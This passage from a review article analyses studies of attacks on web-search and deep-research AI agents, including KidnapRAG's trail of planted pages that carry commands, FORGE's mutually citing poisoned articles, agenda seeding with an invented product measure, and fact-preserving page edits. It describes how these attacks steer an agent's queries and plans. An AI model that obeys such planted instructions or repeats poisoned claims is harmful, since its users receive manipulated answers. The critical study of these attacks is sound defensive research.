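where a change of direction is the difference between one step's embedding and the next, and α sets the balance between the two parts. Cosine distance runs from 0 to 2, hence the division by 2.

Their other score, target redirection, measures whether the reasoning ends up nearer to the attacker's answer than to the correct one:

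redirection = [cos(last step, attacker's answer) − cos(first step, attacker's answer)] − [cos(last step, correct answer) − cos(first step, correct answer)]

Over 1,200 sessions, redirection averaged 0.309 in successful attacks and −0.006 in failed ones, and its correlation with success was 0.64. Divergence had a correlation with success of only 0.28, and only 0.10 in WebThinker, whose reasoning diverged almost as much in failed attacks (0.365) as in successful ones (0.389). An agent's reasoning can evidently diverge a lot without the agent giving the attacker's answer, as the trails without a final page also showed.

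Despite the stronger correlation, the measure is more useful for describing a hijacked session than for explaining it. In the orchid run, the model's last thought before answering was that it should output the harmful phrase. If the last reasoning step already contains the attacker's answer, its embedding will be close to that answer, and the score will be high because the attack succeeded.

A third measure reflects the choice of query more directly. After each step, the researchers had the model score two possible next actions, finishing with the correct answer and running the search that the planted pages were meant to prompt. The score is the average probability the model gives to the words of the action, multiplied by a confidence term that falls as the model becomes less certain about each word. Once the agent had read the bait, its score for the correct answer either dropped or failed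 to recover, while the planted search kept a high score through the links.

This is direct evidence that planted pages change the probabilities the model assigns to its next actions. But the pairing is uneven, because partway through a multi-hop question even an undisturbed agent often has good reason to search again instead of answering. Comparing the planted search with the search the agent would otherwise have made would be a better test of steering.

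### When the attacker cannot see the queries

In the main trial, the attacker reads the agent's queries, which some products don't show. The researchers therefore repeated the attack on WebThinker with the reasoning and queries hidden, so the attacker had to work from the user's question.

| Model | Question set | Success, queries visible | Success, queries hidden | Best rival, queries hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
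| QwQ-32B | HotpotQA | 51% | 38% | 4% |
| | MuSiQue | 57% | 30% | 4% |
| | 2WikiMultihopQA | 46% | 36% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | HotpotQA | 23% | 23% | 12% |
| | MuSiQue | 53% | 33% | 14% |
| | 2WikiMultihopQA | 39% | 24% | 4% |

On average, the attack kept about two-thirds of its success. This fits how a trail works, since the attacker has to guess only one early query.

The results for correct answers are more mixed. With DeepSeek, the share of correct answers on the three sets was 47%, 14% and 40% under the hidden-query attack. It was practically the same under PARADOX, an earlier attack by some of the same researchers, at 50%, 12% and 38%. QwQ, however, lost more correct answers to KidnapRAG than to the rival attacks on all three sets.

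The test still gives the attacker the exact question in advance, so it doesn't cover attackers who plant pages on a topic without knowing what users will ask.

### How easy retrieval was

This trial's setup strongly favored the attack. The planted document began with the agent's own query and came in five versions. WebThinker read only the top five documents, so the planted versions could push every genuine page out of the results.

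The settings probably helped the attack too. Choi and colleagues ran ReAct with a fixed random seed and at temperature zero, which makes a model choose its most probable words. The agent's first query in the attacked run should therefore match the one the attacker had recorded. A commercial agent may word its queries differently each time, and bait written for a recorded query might not rank for the new one. The hidden-query test reduces this advantage somewhat, but only in WebThinker.

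An invented name gives weaker protection with an embedding retriever, but the five versions of each link page also make up for this because they can fill all five places.

On the web, the planted pages would also have to get into a search engine's index and outrank established sites. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this and mention indexing delays, source filters, domain authority and moderation as possible obstacles. Their success rates are best read as the chance that the attack works once the planted pages are at the top of the results.

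*SafeSearch* (2025), a test by Dong, Guo and colleagues, skips the ranking problem more openly. It inserts one unreliable website, written by a language model, into genuine search results for each of 300 test cases. They did this partly to avoid the cost of manipulating a real search engine and the harm to ordinary users. Luo and colleagues place this method at C3 on their scale, the level at which an attacker can put entries directly into the result list.

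They assign the same level to *Breadcrumbing Search Agents* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), an attack on agents that search over many rounds. At that level, an attacker doesn't need an invented name to avoid competing pages and could in principle answer each query as it arrives. Success rates from such an attack would be weak evidence of how well someone who can only publish pages would do.

### Orders as well as claims

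All of KidnapRAG's pages contain commands. Those in the bait and links tell the agent to run a particular search, and the one in the final page tells it to output a particular phrase. The attack is therefore a prompt injection spread across several pages. None of the ablations removes the commands while keeping the claims, so it is hard to say how much of the steering would remain if the pages only made a search look worthwhile.

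The choice of target adds to the difficulty. A harmful phrase in reply to a question about orchids is easy to count and shows that the attacker controlled the output, but it would alarm any user who read it. An attacker with something to sell would want a believable answer. That might be easier to get from the model because it fits the question, or harder because genuine pages would contradict it.

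The four models are also old. They came out between September 2024 and March 2025, so the newest was 16 months old when the trial appeared, and developers have since worked hard to train models to ignore commands in retrieved text. Luo and colleagues, using a different sandbox and other models, found prompt injection nearly ineffective. Choi and colleagues tested KidnapRAG against several defences, and it remained partly successful in most cases, but they used the same four models.

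They also did not test agents that plan, check their own results or divide the work among several models. Both designs they tested work step by step, so a page that controls the next query controls the whole session, not just one branch.

In the orchid run, just before its first search for the made-up person, the model wrote that it needed to follow the instructions, which gives some idea of what it was responding to.

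## Experiments that separate a poisoned plan from poisoned evidence

Planted pages can damage a report by changing which searches the agent runs, or by turning up in searches it would have run anyway. Scoring only the finished answer can't separate these two effects. Pan and colleagues tried to measure them separately in their FORGE study of July 2026. Unlike KidnapRAG, FORGE uses planted articles that contain no instructions for the agent, and its main target is an agent that plans its research instead of working step by step.

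### Articles that cite one another

The attacker starts with a narrative, a set of false or slanted claims that they want the report to repeat, and breaks it into five steps. Each step gets its own article. The article opens with something few readers would dispute and argues from there to its step, so the step looks like a conclusion instead of a bare assertion.

Each article also builds on the earlier ones and cites them as established results. The first states a premise, the next three add causes and supporting findings, and the last presents the narrative as the conclusion that all the earlier work supports. Pan and colleagues reason that a single article reads like an unsupported opinion, and that several unconnected articles that agree can look like coincidence. Articles that cite one another look like a small literature, even though one attacker is behind them all.

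The attacker wants the planner's first search to return some of these articles, so that a subtask on the same subject will retrieve the rest. In the case that Pan and colleagues trace from start to finish, the user asks about the current status of commercial nuclear fusion. The attacker's narrative is that the mainstream approach, which confines hot gas with magnets, has failed and been replaced by sonofusion, which tries to produce fusion from collapsing bubbles in a liquid. The agent wrote a subtask on sonofusion. Over the whole run, planted articles made up 86% of the documents it retrieved, and 77% of its subtasks matched the narrative. An undisturbed agent might mention sonofusion in a survey of fusion research, but it would be unlikely to devote three-quarters of its plan to it. This was a bad case, with a score almost twice the average for the study's 25 questions.

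### Scoring a whole report

A long report can repeat one of the attacker's claims in passing or adopt the whole narrative, so a plain yes or no tells the reader little. Pan and colleagues use a measure they call PRISM. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, extracts 30 claims from the report and ten from each planted article. It sorts the report's claims into five types and judges whether each one matches any planted claim. The score is

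PRISM = (total weight of the matching claims) / (total weight of all 30 claims)

and the weight of a claim depends on its type.

| Type of claim | Weight | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 4 | States something a reader could check |
| Prescriptive | 5 | Recommends an action or policy |
| Evaluative | 6 | Compares the quality of things |
| Causal | 7 | Explains why something happens |
| Framing | 8 | Sets how the reader should see the topic |

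Suppose a report has 14 factual claims and four of each other type. The weights add up to 160. If the four matching claims are all factual, PRISM is 16/160, or 10%. If they are all framing claims, it is 32/160, or 20%, even though the report contains the same number of planted claims.

Pan and colleagues chose these weights by judgment. They argue that framing and causal claims are harder to check and have more influence on what a reader later thinks, but they have no reader data on which to base the numbers. The main patterns don't seem to depend on the choice, since they held under five other weighting schemes. The choice of judge matters somewhat more. Seven models scoring the same ten runs gave averages between 23.8% and 28.2%.

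Human labelers also checked 300 of the judge's decisions about whether a claim matched and agreed with 94.7% of them. Of the 150 claims the judge had marked as not matching, nine did match, and of the 150 it had marked as matching, seven didn't. The judge marks most claims in most reports as not matching, so misses should outnumber false alarms. If those error rates hold throughout, the true figures would be about three to five points higher than the published ones, and the gaps between conditions would stay nearly the same.

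The list of planted claims also grows with the attack. One article supplies ten claims and five articles supply fifty, so the same report has more chances to match a claim when the attacker plants more articles. Some of those claims may also be true, because every article starts from an uncontroversial premise. It would help to know how a clean report scores against all fifty claims. Pan and colleagues give 0.0% for reports with no attack, but they don't explain whether they compared those reports with the planted claims. If they used an empty list, the formula gives zero whatever the report contains.

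### The trial and its averages

In the experiments, gpt-researcher used OpenAI's o4-mini to write the plan, gpt-4o-mini to search and filter, and gpt-4.1 to write the sub-reports and the final report. The 25 questions fell into five categories, such as trend forecasting and method comparison.

In the network setting, planted articles had to outrank real web results to reach the model. In the local setting, the attacker controls the agent's own document store and faces no competing evidence. Averaging the category scores that Pan and colleagues print gives these results:

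| PRISM by number of planted articles | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network setting | 12.6% | 15.8% | 23.6% | 24.7% | 26.4% |
| Local setting | 17.9% | 24.6% | 26.1% | 24.9% | 28.0% |

The columns differ in content as well as in the number of articles. For the smaller attacks, Pan and colleagues took articles from the start of the chain, so the one-article attack contains only the premise. The article that states the whole narrative appears only in the last column.

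Even in the network setting, planted articles probably competed with few genuine documents. Planted content appeared in 23.7% of the retrieved documents with one planted article and in 52.3% with five. One article can supply nearly a quarter of the results only if each search kept about four documents, unless the count treats pieces of one article separately.

The topic made a large difference. With five articles in the network setting, forecasting questions averaged 35.1% and method comparisons 14.2%. Forecasting questions lend themselves to causal stories and broad framing, while a comparison of two named methods gives the planner an obvious list of subtasks, which may leave less room for a planted one.

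To find out which parts of the articles matter, Pan and colleagues removed them one at a time on ten of the questions. The full attack scored 38.5%. Articles that still argued step by step but didn't form a chain scored 27.9%, and articles that did neither scored 20.6%. PoisonedRAG, which has no such structure, scored 23.0%, so well over half of the full score doesn't depend on that structure. These ten questions were also easier targets than the other fifteen, which must have averaged only about 18% if the averages for the ten and for all 25 came from the same runs.

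The chain of citations adds 10.6 points, but this comparison doesn't show how, because Pan and colleagues scored only the reports here, not the subtasks. The connected articles may change the subtasks the planner writes, or they may affect only the model that writes the report.

### Swapping the plans

In the transplant experiment, Pan and colleagues took the list of subtasks from a run with one planted article and the list from a run with five. They then reran the research with each list held fixed, and planted either one article or five in the searches. They tested all four combinations on all 25 questions in the network setting.

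| PRISM | One article in the searches | Five articles in the searches |
|---|---|---|
| Plan from a one-article run | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Plan from a five-article run | 22.8% | 29.5% |

Holding the plan fixed prevents extra articles from affecting what the agent decides to investigate, so any effect they have must come from the agent reading them. With the plan from the one-article run, adding four more articles had no effect. Changing only the plan raised the score by 8.7 points, even though the searches still contained a single planted article.

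Of the 15.4-point rise from 14.1% to 29.5%, 8.7 points come from the changed plan alone and none from the extra articles alone. The remaining 6.7 points appear only when the agent has both. This is what one would expect if subtasks work like queries, because more planted articles help the attacker only if the agent searches for them. Pan and colleagues conclude that the steered subtask list is the mechanism behind the report's contamination, not just a correlate of it.

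The result more firmly supports a weaker version of that conclusion, that the plan matters and the number of planted articles matters much less when the plan doesn't call for them. Several things about the experiment complicate the stronger claim.

The experiment has no run with a clean plan. Even in the one-article run, 21.7% of the plan's sub-questions matched the narrative, compared with almost none when nobody planted anything. The 14.1% baseline therefore already includes some steering. Testing five planted articles with a plan from an undisturbed run would show what planted evidence can do on its own.

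It's also unclear whether the agent read the four extra articles. They could have had no effect because they never ranked for the unchanged subtasks, or because the model read them and gave them no weight. Pan and colleagues favour the first explanation, but they don't report how many planted articles reached the model in each of the four combinations. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) handles this better by recording exactly what the model saw in each run, separately from what the experimenters planted.

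Some of the plan's effect may not come from retrieval. A subtask such as "why magnetic fusion failed" already contains the attacker's claim, and the model that writes the sub-report might repeat it whatever its search returns. This could explain how the five-article plan scored 22.8% with only the opening article in the searches, since that article doesn't state the narrative. The transplant measures the total effect of the subtask list, including the effect of any claims in the subtasks.

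### How far the averages move between runs

Two of the four combinations repeat conditions from Pan and colleagues' main trial, so they show how stable the averages are. The one-article plan with one article scored 14.1% in the transplant and 12.6% in the main trial. The five-article plan with five articles scored 29.5% and 26.4%. These differences of 1.5 and 3.1 points are tolerable given a plan effect of 8.7 points.

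A more worrying problem is that Pan and colleagues got different results for three planted articles in two tests. Both tests used the same 25 questions in the network setting, but PRISM was 23.6% in the main trial and stayed between 13% and 16% in a separate test of research depth. Either the tests differed in some unreported setting, or an average over 25 questions can change by eight to eleven points from one batch of runs to another. If the second explanation is right, chance could produce a difference as large as the plan effect.

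Pan and colleagues give no error bars for the transplant, but in a test on another open-source agent, DeerFlow, they report an average of 15.9% with a standard deviation of 17.0 points across ten questions. If scores on gpt-researcher vary as much, an average over 25 questions has a standard error of about 3.4 points. Using the same questions in all four combinations removes some of that noise, but not the part that comes from the models writing a different report each time. The exact tie at 14.1% must be partly luck, because it compares two sets of 25 freshly written reports.

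The plans also differ less than one would expect from the scores. The share of sub-questions matching the narrative rose only from 21.7% with one article to 29.6% with five. In a ten-question plan, that is less than one additional steered question, yet the swap raised PRISM by 8.7 points with one article in the searches and by 15.4 with five.

The count of matching questions may miss the important difference. A planner that has read only the premise might ask about a background issue, while one that has read all five articles might ask directly about the attacker's conclusion. Both questions would count as matching, but the second would help the attacker much more. Alternatively, some of the gain may have nothing to do with steering. Repeating the whole experiment with several plans per question would help decide between these explanations without any new planted material.

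### Deeper research

In the depth test, PRISM didn't rise steadily as the research went deeper, much as the planted share levelled off in the earlier invented example. FORGE's account of the planning loop, however, implies that contamination should compound, because each level gives planted articles another chance to influence the agent.

The branching structure of gpt-researcher may explain why the share of steered branches does not grow with depth. Suppose one of four first-level branches is steered and each branch produces two more. Two of the eight branches at the next level then descend from the steered one, which is still a quarter. The share would grow only if planted articles also reached the descendants of the clean branches, which run different searches.

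Deeper research can still do harm when the percentage stays flat. PRISM always uses 30 claims, however long the report is, so if deeper research produces longer reports, the same percentage would represent more planted material in total.

Depth also changed the form of the planted material, which appeared mainly as framing in shallow runs and more often as factual claims in deeper ones. For a question about industrial policy, the depth-2 report argued that neutral markets are a myth, while the depth-4 report described invented economic mechanisms with precise numbers, including a 250% rise in patents per worker. Pan and colleagues argue that repeated summarising strips out the wording that would mark a claim as one source's opinion. PRISM gives a factual claim half the weight of a framing claim, so the score should have fallen if the number of matching claims had stayed constant while they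 shifted from framing to fact. It didn't fall, which suggests that deeper reports contained somewhat more matching claims, unless the reports as a whole also became more factual.

This test therefore provides little support for the claim that contamination compounds across levels. The evidence that opinions turn into apparent facts is better, although it comes from the same unstable set of runs.

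### When the false document arrives

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Deep Research Reliable?* that planted documents did more damage when they arrived late than when they arrived early. If steering the plan were the main way to corrupt a report, the early documents should have done more. The researchers inserted false documents into the material available to two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, for 100 research tasks. Each document supported a specific false conclusion, and a report counted as corrupted only if it endorsed that conclusion as its own.

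A document that entered before the research began led to adoption in 40.5% of reports on average, compared with 44.2% for one that entered during the research. Adoption was much higher when the document arrived just before the agent wrote its report. The agent had finished searching by then, so the document couldn't have influenced any query. Planted evidence can evidently do a great deal of harm without changing the plan.

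Across all the configurations Zhu and colleagues tested, a single false document raised adoption from zero to 54.7%, and further documents added little. FORGE's PRISM score, by contrast, doubled between one article and five. Most of this difference is probably because every document in the test by Zhu and colleagues supports the whole false conclusion, so further ones only repeat it, while FORGE's first article contains just the first step of an argument. The measures also aren't comparable, since PRISM is a share of claims in each report and the adoption rate is a share of reports.

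The results from Zhu and colleagues make it risky to generalise from gpt-researcher to a rule that the plan is decisive, because the balance between plan and evidence probably depends on how much of the attacker's case each document contains. They don't refute the transplant result, since the study wasn't designed to test steering and an early document has more time to drop out of the agent's working notes or be contradicted by other evidence.

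Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five search-enabled models had all identified as misleading when asked to verify them. Agents built on models from the same families still adopted the documents' conclusions. The ability to catch a falsehood when asked to check it therefore didn't ensure that an agent would check it during a long task.

### Documents that keep an agent searching

Retrieved text can also influence whether the agent searches again. Xu and colleagues studied this without planting documents or modifying the agent, which was based on Qwen2.5-7B. They used the faulty retriever described earlier, which behaves normally until a trigger appears in the user's question and then returns a different selection of genuine Wikipedia passages.

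To control the length of a search, they trained a separate model on records of earlier sessions. It learned to score how strongly a passage is associated with stopping by contrasting passages from the last round before an answer with passages from earlier rounds. In the strongest version of the attack, they taught the retriever to favour passages with low stopping scores on triggered questions. They tested three strengths of the attack on 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA and the trivia collection TriviaQA. The F1 score in the table measures the word overlap between an answer and the correct one, from 0 to 100.

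| Strength | Question set | Searches, no trigger | Searches, trigger | F1, no trigger | F1, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | HotpotQA | 2.1 | 2.5 | 56 | 44 |
| Low | TriviaQA | 1.5 | 1.9 | 80 | 71 |
| Medium | HotpotQA | 2.2 | 3.3 | 56 | 29 |
| Medium | TriviaQA | 1.5 | 2.6 | 80 | 60 |
| High | HotpotQA | 2.2 | 4.0 | 55 | 26 |
| High | TriviaQA | 1.5 | 2.9 | 81 | 57 |

The trigger lengthened searches by between 16% and 88%, and answers got worse as searches got longer. An agent normally recovers from a bad result by searching again, but here every new search went through the same faulty retriever. At the highest strength, the agent accumulated over 80% more text and took over 80% longer to answer.

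This confirms that retrieved documents affect the decision to continue, since nothing else in the system changed. It is less clear that the stopping scores caused the longer searches, because searches also became longer with the weakest version, which favoured passages with relatively high stopping scores. In another attack, Xu and colleagues trained the retriever to return one page, on Pavia Cathedral, whatever the question. They weren't trying to change search length, but with one of the retrievers the average length rose from 2.2 to 3.0 on HotpotQA and from 1.6 to 2.5 on TriviaQA. The simplest explanation is that an agent keeps searching when it lacks useful evidence.

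An attacker who can only publish pages would find this harder. The faulty retriever both hides the genuine answer and promotes something else, whereas a publisher can hide a genuine page only by outranking it. The trial is therefore better evidence about how agents decide to stop searching than about what planted text could achieve.

### Documents that make an agent stop

A page that seems to answer the question should have the opposite effect, and Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well* reports that it does. The paper tested two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, on questions from BrowseComp, a difficult test whose answers must satisfy several clues at once. The agents used keyword ranking to search the fixed collection from *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), which contains pages that support each clue, instead of the live web.

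The false answers were mistakes that four commercial models had made on the same questions, so they were at least plausible. After filtering, 641 questions remained, each with a correct answer, a false answer and planted text supporting the false one.

In the controlled version, the researchers put a planted document directly into the results of one of the agents' first five searches. The agents gave the false answer about 80% of the time, and the choice of search made little difference. Accuracy fell from over 20% to nearly zero. The agents also made far fewer searches on average and reported higher confidence in their answers.

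The researchers then added the planted documents to a collection of more than 100,000 others and left the agents to find them. With one document per question, matched to all of the question's clues, the larger model gave the false answer 22.9% of the time and its accuracy fell from 21.9% to 9.0%. With three documents per question, each supporting a single fact, the false answer appeared 18.5% of the time. The three-document attack requires the attacker to know less about what the user will ask.

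The gap between 80% and 22.9% gives a rough estimate of how often the agent found the planted page. If an agent that reads the page accepts it 80% of the time in both settings, the page reached the agent on about 29% of the questions. The attacker's main obstacle would then be getting the page retrieved, even when it was written for the exact question.

Salesforce interprets the drop in searches as a shift from looking for an answer to trying to verify the one the agent has found, which the agent often reports even when it finds no support. That would be a form of steering, because the planted page supplies the claim that the remaining queries check. But the drop alone doesn't establish that this shift happened. An agent that finds a page satisfying every clue has a good reason to stop searching, and it would presumably also stop after reading an equally complete page that was true.

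The experiment needed a comparison with a correct document of the same form, placed at the same point in the search. If agents reduced their searches as much after a true page as after a false one, they would be responding normally to an apparent answer, and the fault would be that they check too little in general. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) uses a related design in which every added document is factually correct but answers a slightly different question from the user's. An agent that gives the answer to that other question has failed to notice the mismatch, which is a different weakness from believing a false claim.

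Some details of the Salesforce test may also have helped the attack. The 120B model was one of the agents and also wrote the planted documents, and it may be more likely to accept text in its own style. Both agents failed on more than three-quarters of the questions without any attack, so they would often have had no competing answer when they found the planted one. The post also advertises the company's product for protecting agents. But the researchers counted only exact matches with the false answer, which would miss some successful attacks.

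*DeepStress* (2026) measures how agents reword their queries as the experimenters make the retrieved documents worse. gpt-5-nano put quotation marks around part of its query, to force an exact match, about 30% of the time when every document was relevant and about 50% of the time when none was. Some agents also began searching for official or reliable sources as the documents became less trustworthy. The response varied a lot, and one agent almost never used quotation marks. Bad documents can therefore make an agent search more carefully if it recognises that they are bad, but the planted pages in the Salesforce test looked like exactly what the agent wanted.

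## Sandbox comparisons of steering without instructions

Choi and colleagues used a trail of commands, whereas Pan and colleagues changed an agent's plan with articles that contained no commands. The two trials used different agents and models, so their results can't show which kind of text works better. Luo and colleagues tested both kinds of text in one sandbox, alongside ordinary generative engine optimization (GEO).

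They call their own attack agenda seeding. The attacker invents a measure of product quality. One planted page says reviewers overlook this measure, and other planted pages report that the attacker's product does best on it. An agent that takes the measure seriously will probably look it up, and only the attacker has written about it.

### An invented market

The sandbox covers 20 real product categories, such as portable power stations, robot vacuums and electric cargo bikes. For each category, the experimenters invented five products and fixed their scores on four ordinary buying criteria. One product leads on three of the four and is the correct recommendation. The attacker wants the agent to recommend the third-ranked product, the target. Because the brands are fictitious, the answer can't come from a language model's training data.

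The sandbox's web pages are synthetic. The language model Qwen3.7-Plus wrote 18 honest pages per category from the score table: five reviews of single products, three comparisons, four forum threads, three buying guides and three news articles. All 360 pages share one index, so a search about power stations can also return pages about vacuums. In a "sparse" version, the category in question keeps only six honest pages, to imitate a topic that few people write about. The search engine ranks pages by keyword match (BM25) and returns four results per query.

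Each attacker has the same budget, which means three new pages on three new domains. None of them knows what queries the agent will write. They use the pages differently:

- In the GEO attack, an expert review, a comparison and a forum thread call the target the best product overall, with statistics and expert quotations.
- The injection attack uses the same three pages and adds one sentence to each, asking AI assistants to make the target their top pick.
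- In agenda seeding, one page is a buying guide that introduces the invented measure. The second is a laboratory report on the measure and the third is a technical explainer, and both put the target far ahead.

The planted page is a buying guide that reaches the same conclusion as the honest pages, never names the target, and doesn't reveal which product does best on the measure. A fact-checker looking at its product recommendations would find nothing wrong.

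The contest is unequal even with equal numbers of pages. The honest pages all come from one score table, so a GEO page that calls the target the best contradicts every one of them. Reviewers of real products disagree more, so GEO pages would meet less contradiction on the web. Nothing contradicts agenda seeding, because no honest page mentions the invented measure. The sandbox therefore probably makes GEO look weaker, compared with agenda seeding, than it would be on the web.

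### One run from bait to recommendation

The agent begins with three queries. After each round of searching, it takes notes on every source, lists what is still unresolved, and writes two or three follow-up queries. After three rounds, it writes a report of 300 to 500 words from its notes, with citations, a full ranking and a top pick.

In the run that Luo and colleagues trace, Kimi-K3 answers a question about portable power stations. The correct answer, "Wattix Grid", leads on three of the four criteria, and the target, "Ampere Flow", leads on none. The agent's first queries are general, and their results include the bait guide and the explainer. The guide introduces an invented index of how steadily a power station handles sudden changes in load. In the second round, the agent searches for the index by name and finds the laboratory report. The agent's final report ranks Ampere Flow first.

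No page told the agent to search for the index. Unlike the orchid run, with its five searches for an unknown person, this run would look normal in a query log, because someone researching power stations might well look up a technical index.

The run is a less clear example of steering than it first appears, though, because the explainer the agent read in the first round already put Ampere Flow ahead on the index. The follow-up search found a second planted source that seemed to confirm the first, so it may have strengthened a preference the agent already had.

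### How often it worked

The comparison between attacks uses 800 of the 3,520 research runs reported in the abstract. Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash each ran twice per category in each condition, and Kimi-K3, which costs more, ran once. That gives 100 runs for each of the four conditions (no attack and the three attacks) in each version, dense and sparse. Luo and colleagues don't itemise the rest, but the group sizes they report suggest that about 2,500 runs tested defences and 240 tested agenda seeding with something removed.

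Each attacked run is paired with a clean run of the same category and repetition. The software reuses the model's earlier responses until the first planted page appears, so the two runs are identical up to that point. The exact McNemar test counts only the pairs whose outcomes differ. For example, GEO succeeded in six sparse runs, and the clean runs never chose the target. If both directions were equally likely, six differences in the same direction would have a probability of 2 × 0.5⁶, or 0.031.

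| Version | Attack | Target is top pick | 95% interval | Correct product is top pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | None | 0% | 0–4% | 100% |
| | GEO | 0% | 0–4% | 98% |
| | GEO and injection | 5% | 2–11% | 94% |
| | Agenda seeding | 16% | 10–24% | 80% |
| Sparse | None | 0% | 0–4% | 100% |
| | GEO | 6% | 3–12% | 93% |
| | GEO and injection | 1% | 0–5% | 98% |
| | Agenda seeding | 28% | 20–37% | 64% |

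The intervals come from applying the Wilson formula to the run counts, since the paper gives p-values for these comparisons and shows an interval only as a band in one chart. For agenda seeding against either no attack or GEO, p is below 0.0001 in both versions. But the intervals and the test treat the 100 runs as independent, while the five runs in each of the 20 categories share the same product and honest pages, so the true uncertainty is larger. Agenda seeding improved the target's average rank in 75% of the 40 combinations of category and version, compared with 28% for each of the other attacks, so a few odd categories don't explain the effect.

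GEO failed even though the agent read at least one of its pages in every run and cited one in at least 98%. The agent still agreed with the honest majority. In the sparse version, successes fell from six to one when the injection was added. The added sentence may have led the models to treat the pages as suspect, but a difference of five runs could also be chance.

Results varied widely between models. With agenda seeding, Qwen chose the target in 22.5% of dense runs and 47.5% of sparse ones, while DeepSeek did so in 2.5% and 7.5%. Kimi's rate was 30% in both versions, but this was only six of 20 runs each, with an interval of about 15% to 52%. The overall range of 16% to 28% therefore depends on which models were tested.

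### What the follow-up queries show

The software logged the agent's queries, so the steering can be observed directly. In 72% of dense runs and 88% of sparse runs, at least one query after the first round named the invented measure. Without the attack, no query did.

The agents often searched for the measure without accepting it. Almost every report mentioned it (96% in the dense version and 99% in the sparse one), but the target finished first or second in only 24% of dense runs and 35% of sparse runs. DeepSeek mentioned the measure in all of its reports, yet it put the target first or second in just 7.5% of them. Kimi did so in 35% of its reports and Qwen in 48.8%. Most of the steered runs still recommended another product, but their readers learned about a buying criterion that the attacker had made up.

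The successful runs may not have needed steering. In the dense version, 53% of runs first reached the pages about the measure through a follow-up query, and 40% found them with the general queries of the first round. In the sparse version, 82% found them in the first round. The attack succeeded more often in the sparse version, where there was less need for steering.

The small size of the collection explains much of this. Three queries with four results each give the agent 12 result slots in the first round, while a sparse category has only nine pages, including the planted ones. A dense category has 21 pages, and a full run has 28 to 36 slots. The agent can therefore read most of the pages on a topic without any steering. On the web, it would see a tiny fraction of them, so a page that ranks only for one unusual query would depend much more on steering.

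Luo and colleagues also ran the attack with parts removed, using Qwen and DeepSeek and 80 runs per group. Limiting the agent to one round of searching in the dense version, with no follow-up queries, cut successes from ten to five and the share of reports mentioning the measure from 95% to 65%. Removing the bait page cut successes from ten to eight in the dense version and from 22 to 15 in the sparse one. None of these drops in successes is statistically significant. The single-round limit also reduces the amount of honest evidence the agent sees, so that test changes more than the steering. A defence that blocked some of the searches for the measure left the target's success rate unchanged.

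The five successes in a single round show that agenda seeding can work without steering. Luo and colleagues conclude that getting the new criterion into the agent's evidence matters most, and that the later searches and the bait amplify the effect. The results fit that conclusion better than the idea that steering accounts for the whole effect.

The experimenters present the rates as evidence that the attack is feasible, not as estimates for commercial products. The agent is simple, the honest pages all come from one model, and the models' extended reasoning was switched off. Reasoning might lead a model to question a criterion that nobody else uses, or to investigate it further.

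### Why planted orders worked in one trial and failed in another

In this sandbox, an order addressed to AI assistants made the target the top pick in at most 5% of runs for any version. The trail of orders that Choi and colleagues planted succeeded 23% to 78% of the time.

Comparing similar attacks removes part of the conflict. Luo and colleagues tested a single order about the final recommendation, while the trail used a series of orders, most of them about what to search next. But Choi and colleagues also tested single orders for comparison with the trail. The most basic, which they call the naive attack, succeeded 11% to 33% of the time with Qwen2.5, 5% to 17% with Llama, and at most 6% with the two reasoning models. In Luo and colleagues' sandbox, the rates for individual models ranged from 0% to 10%. The two studies therefore give similar results for a single order, except with Qwen2.5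 and with Llama on one of its three question sets.

The choice of model probably matters most. Fake Completion, which falsely announces that the user's task is finished, often worked on Qwen2.5 but rarely on Llama, although both ran in the same agent. The newer models in the later sandbox may well have resisted orders better, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to show it.

The agents also handle pages differently. A ReAct agent sees a planted order exactly as the attacker wrote it. The agent in the later sandbox writes its report from notes, so an order at the end of a page matters only if it influences those notes or remains in them. WebThinker, in which single orders almost never worked, also passes on a digest instead of the page. This is consistent with the idea that condensing pages weakens planted orders, but WebThinker ran only with reasoning models, so the effect of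 its design can't be separated from that of the model type.

Guaranteed retrieval can't explain the gap by itself, because the agent read the injected pages in every run of the later sandbox. But only three planted pages competed there with six or 18 honest ones that contradicted them, whereas Choi and colleagues' planted pages could displace every honest one.

The two measures of success also differ in difficulty. Choi and colleagues looked only for a harmful phrase in the response, whereas Luo and colleagues required the target to move from third place to first, against the evidence. An agent can add a phrase without changing its conclusion, but developers train models to refuse harmful output, which would make Choi and colleagues' attack harder. Two measures can also give quite different results for the same runs. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web Doesn't Sit Still*, had a language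 model read each agent's full reasoning and judge whether a forged document had deceived the agent. In one set of runs with Qwen3-Max, accuracy fell from 92% to 20%, but they counted only 20% of the attacks as successes.

The effect of an order may also depend on what it asks for. An order to recommend a certain product conflicts with the user's request for honest advice, while an order to look something up resembles an ordinary research step. The later sandbox had no page that told the agent to search for the invented measure. Adding a sentence with that order to the bait guide, while keeping the models, the agent and the honest pages the same, would show whether the order helps the attack or makes the agent suspicious.

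Until someone runs that test, the finding that injection is nearly ineffective applies only to a single injected sentence about the final answer, tested on three recent models in an agent that takes notes. It doesn't show that a trail of orders would fail against the same models.

### Steering with edits that keep the facts

Agenda seeding contains no instructions, but it relies on a false laboratory result. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Salience Induction against Multi-Hop RAG Agents*, tried to avoid falsehoods as well. Their attacker edits a page that the agent would retrieve anyway, such as a Wikipedia article (C2 on the scale of attacker capabilities). The edits make a wrong candidate, the decoy, more prominent than the right one.

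The attacker can move a sentence about the decoy to the top, push the correct fact further down, change the formatting, or add words that express certainty or doubt. The attacker can also insert one true sentence that connects the decoy with the topic, as long as it doesn't claim that the decoy is the answer.

The example question is which drug reverses the active ingredient of Pradaxa, a blood thinner, and the answer is idarucizumab. The edited page adds a true sentence connecting Pradaxa with warfarin, another blood thinner, and opens with the fact that vitamin K counteracts warfarin. It still mentions idarucizumab, but lower down. The agent follows up on warfarin and answers "vitamin K", which is correct for warfarin but not for Pradaxa.

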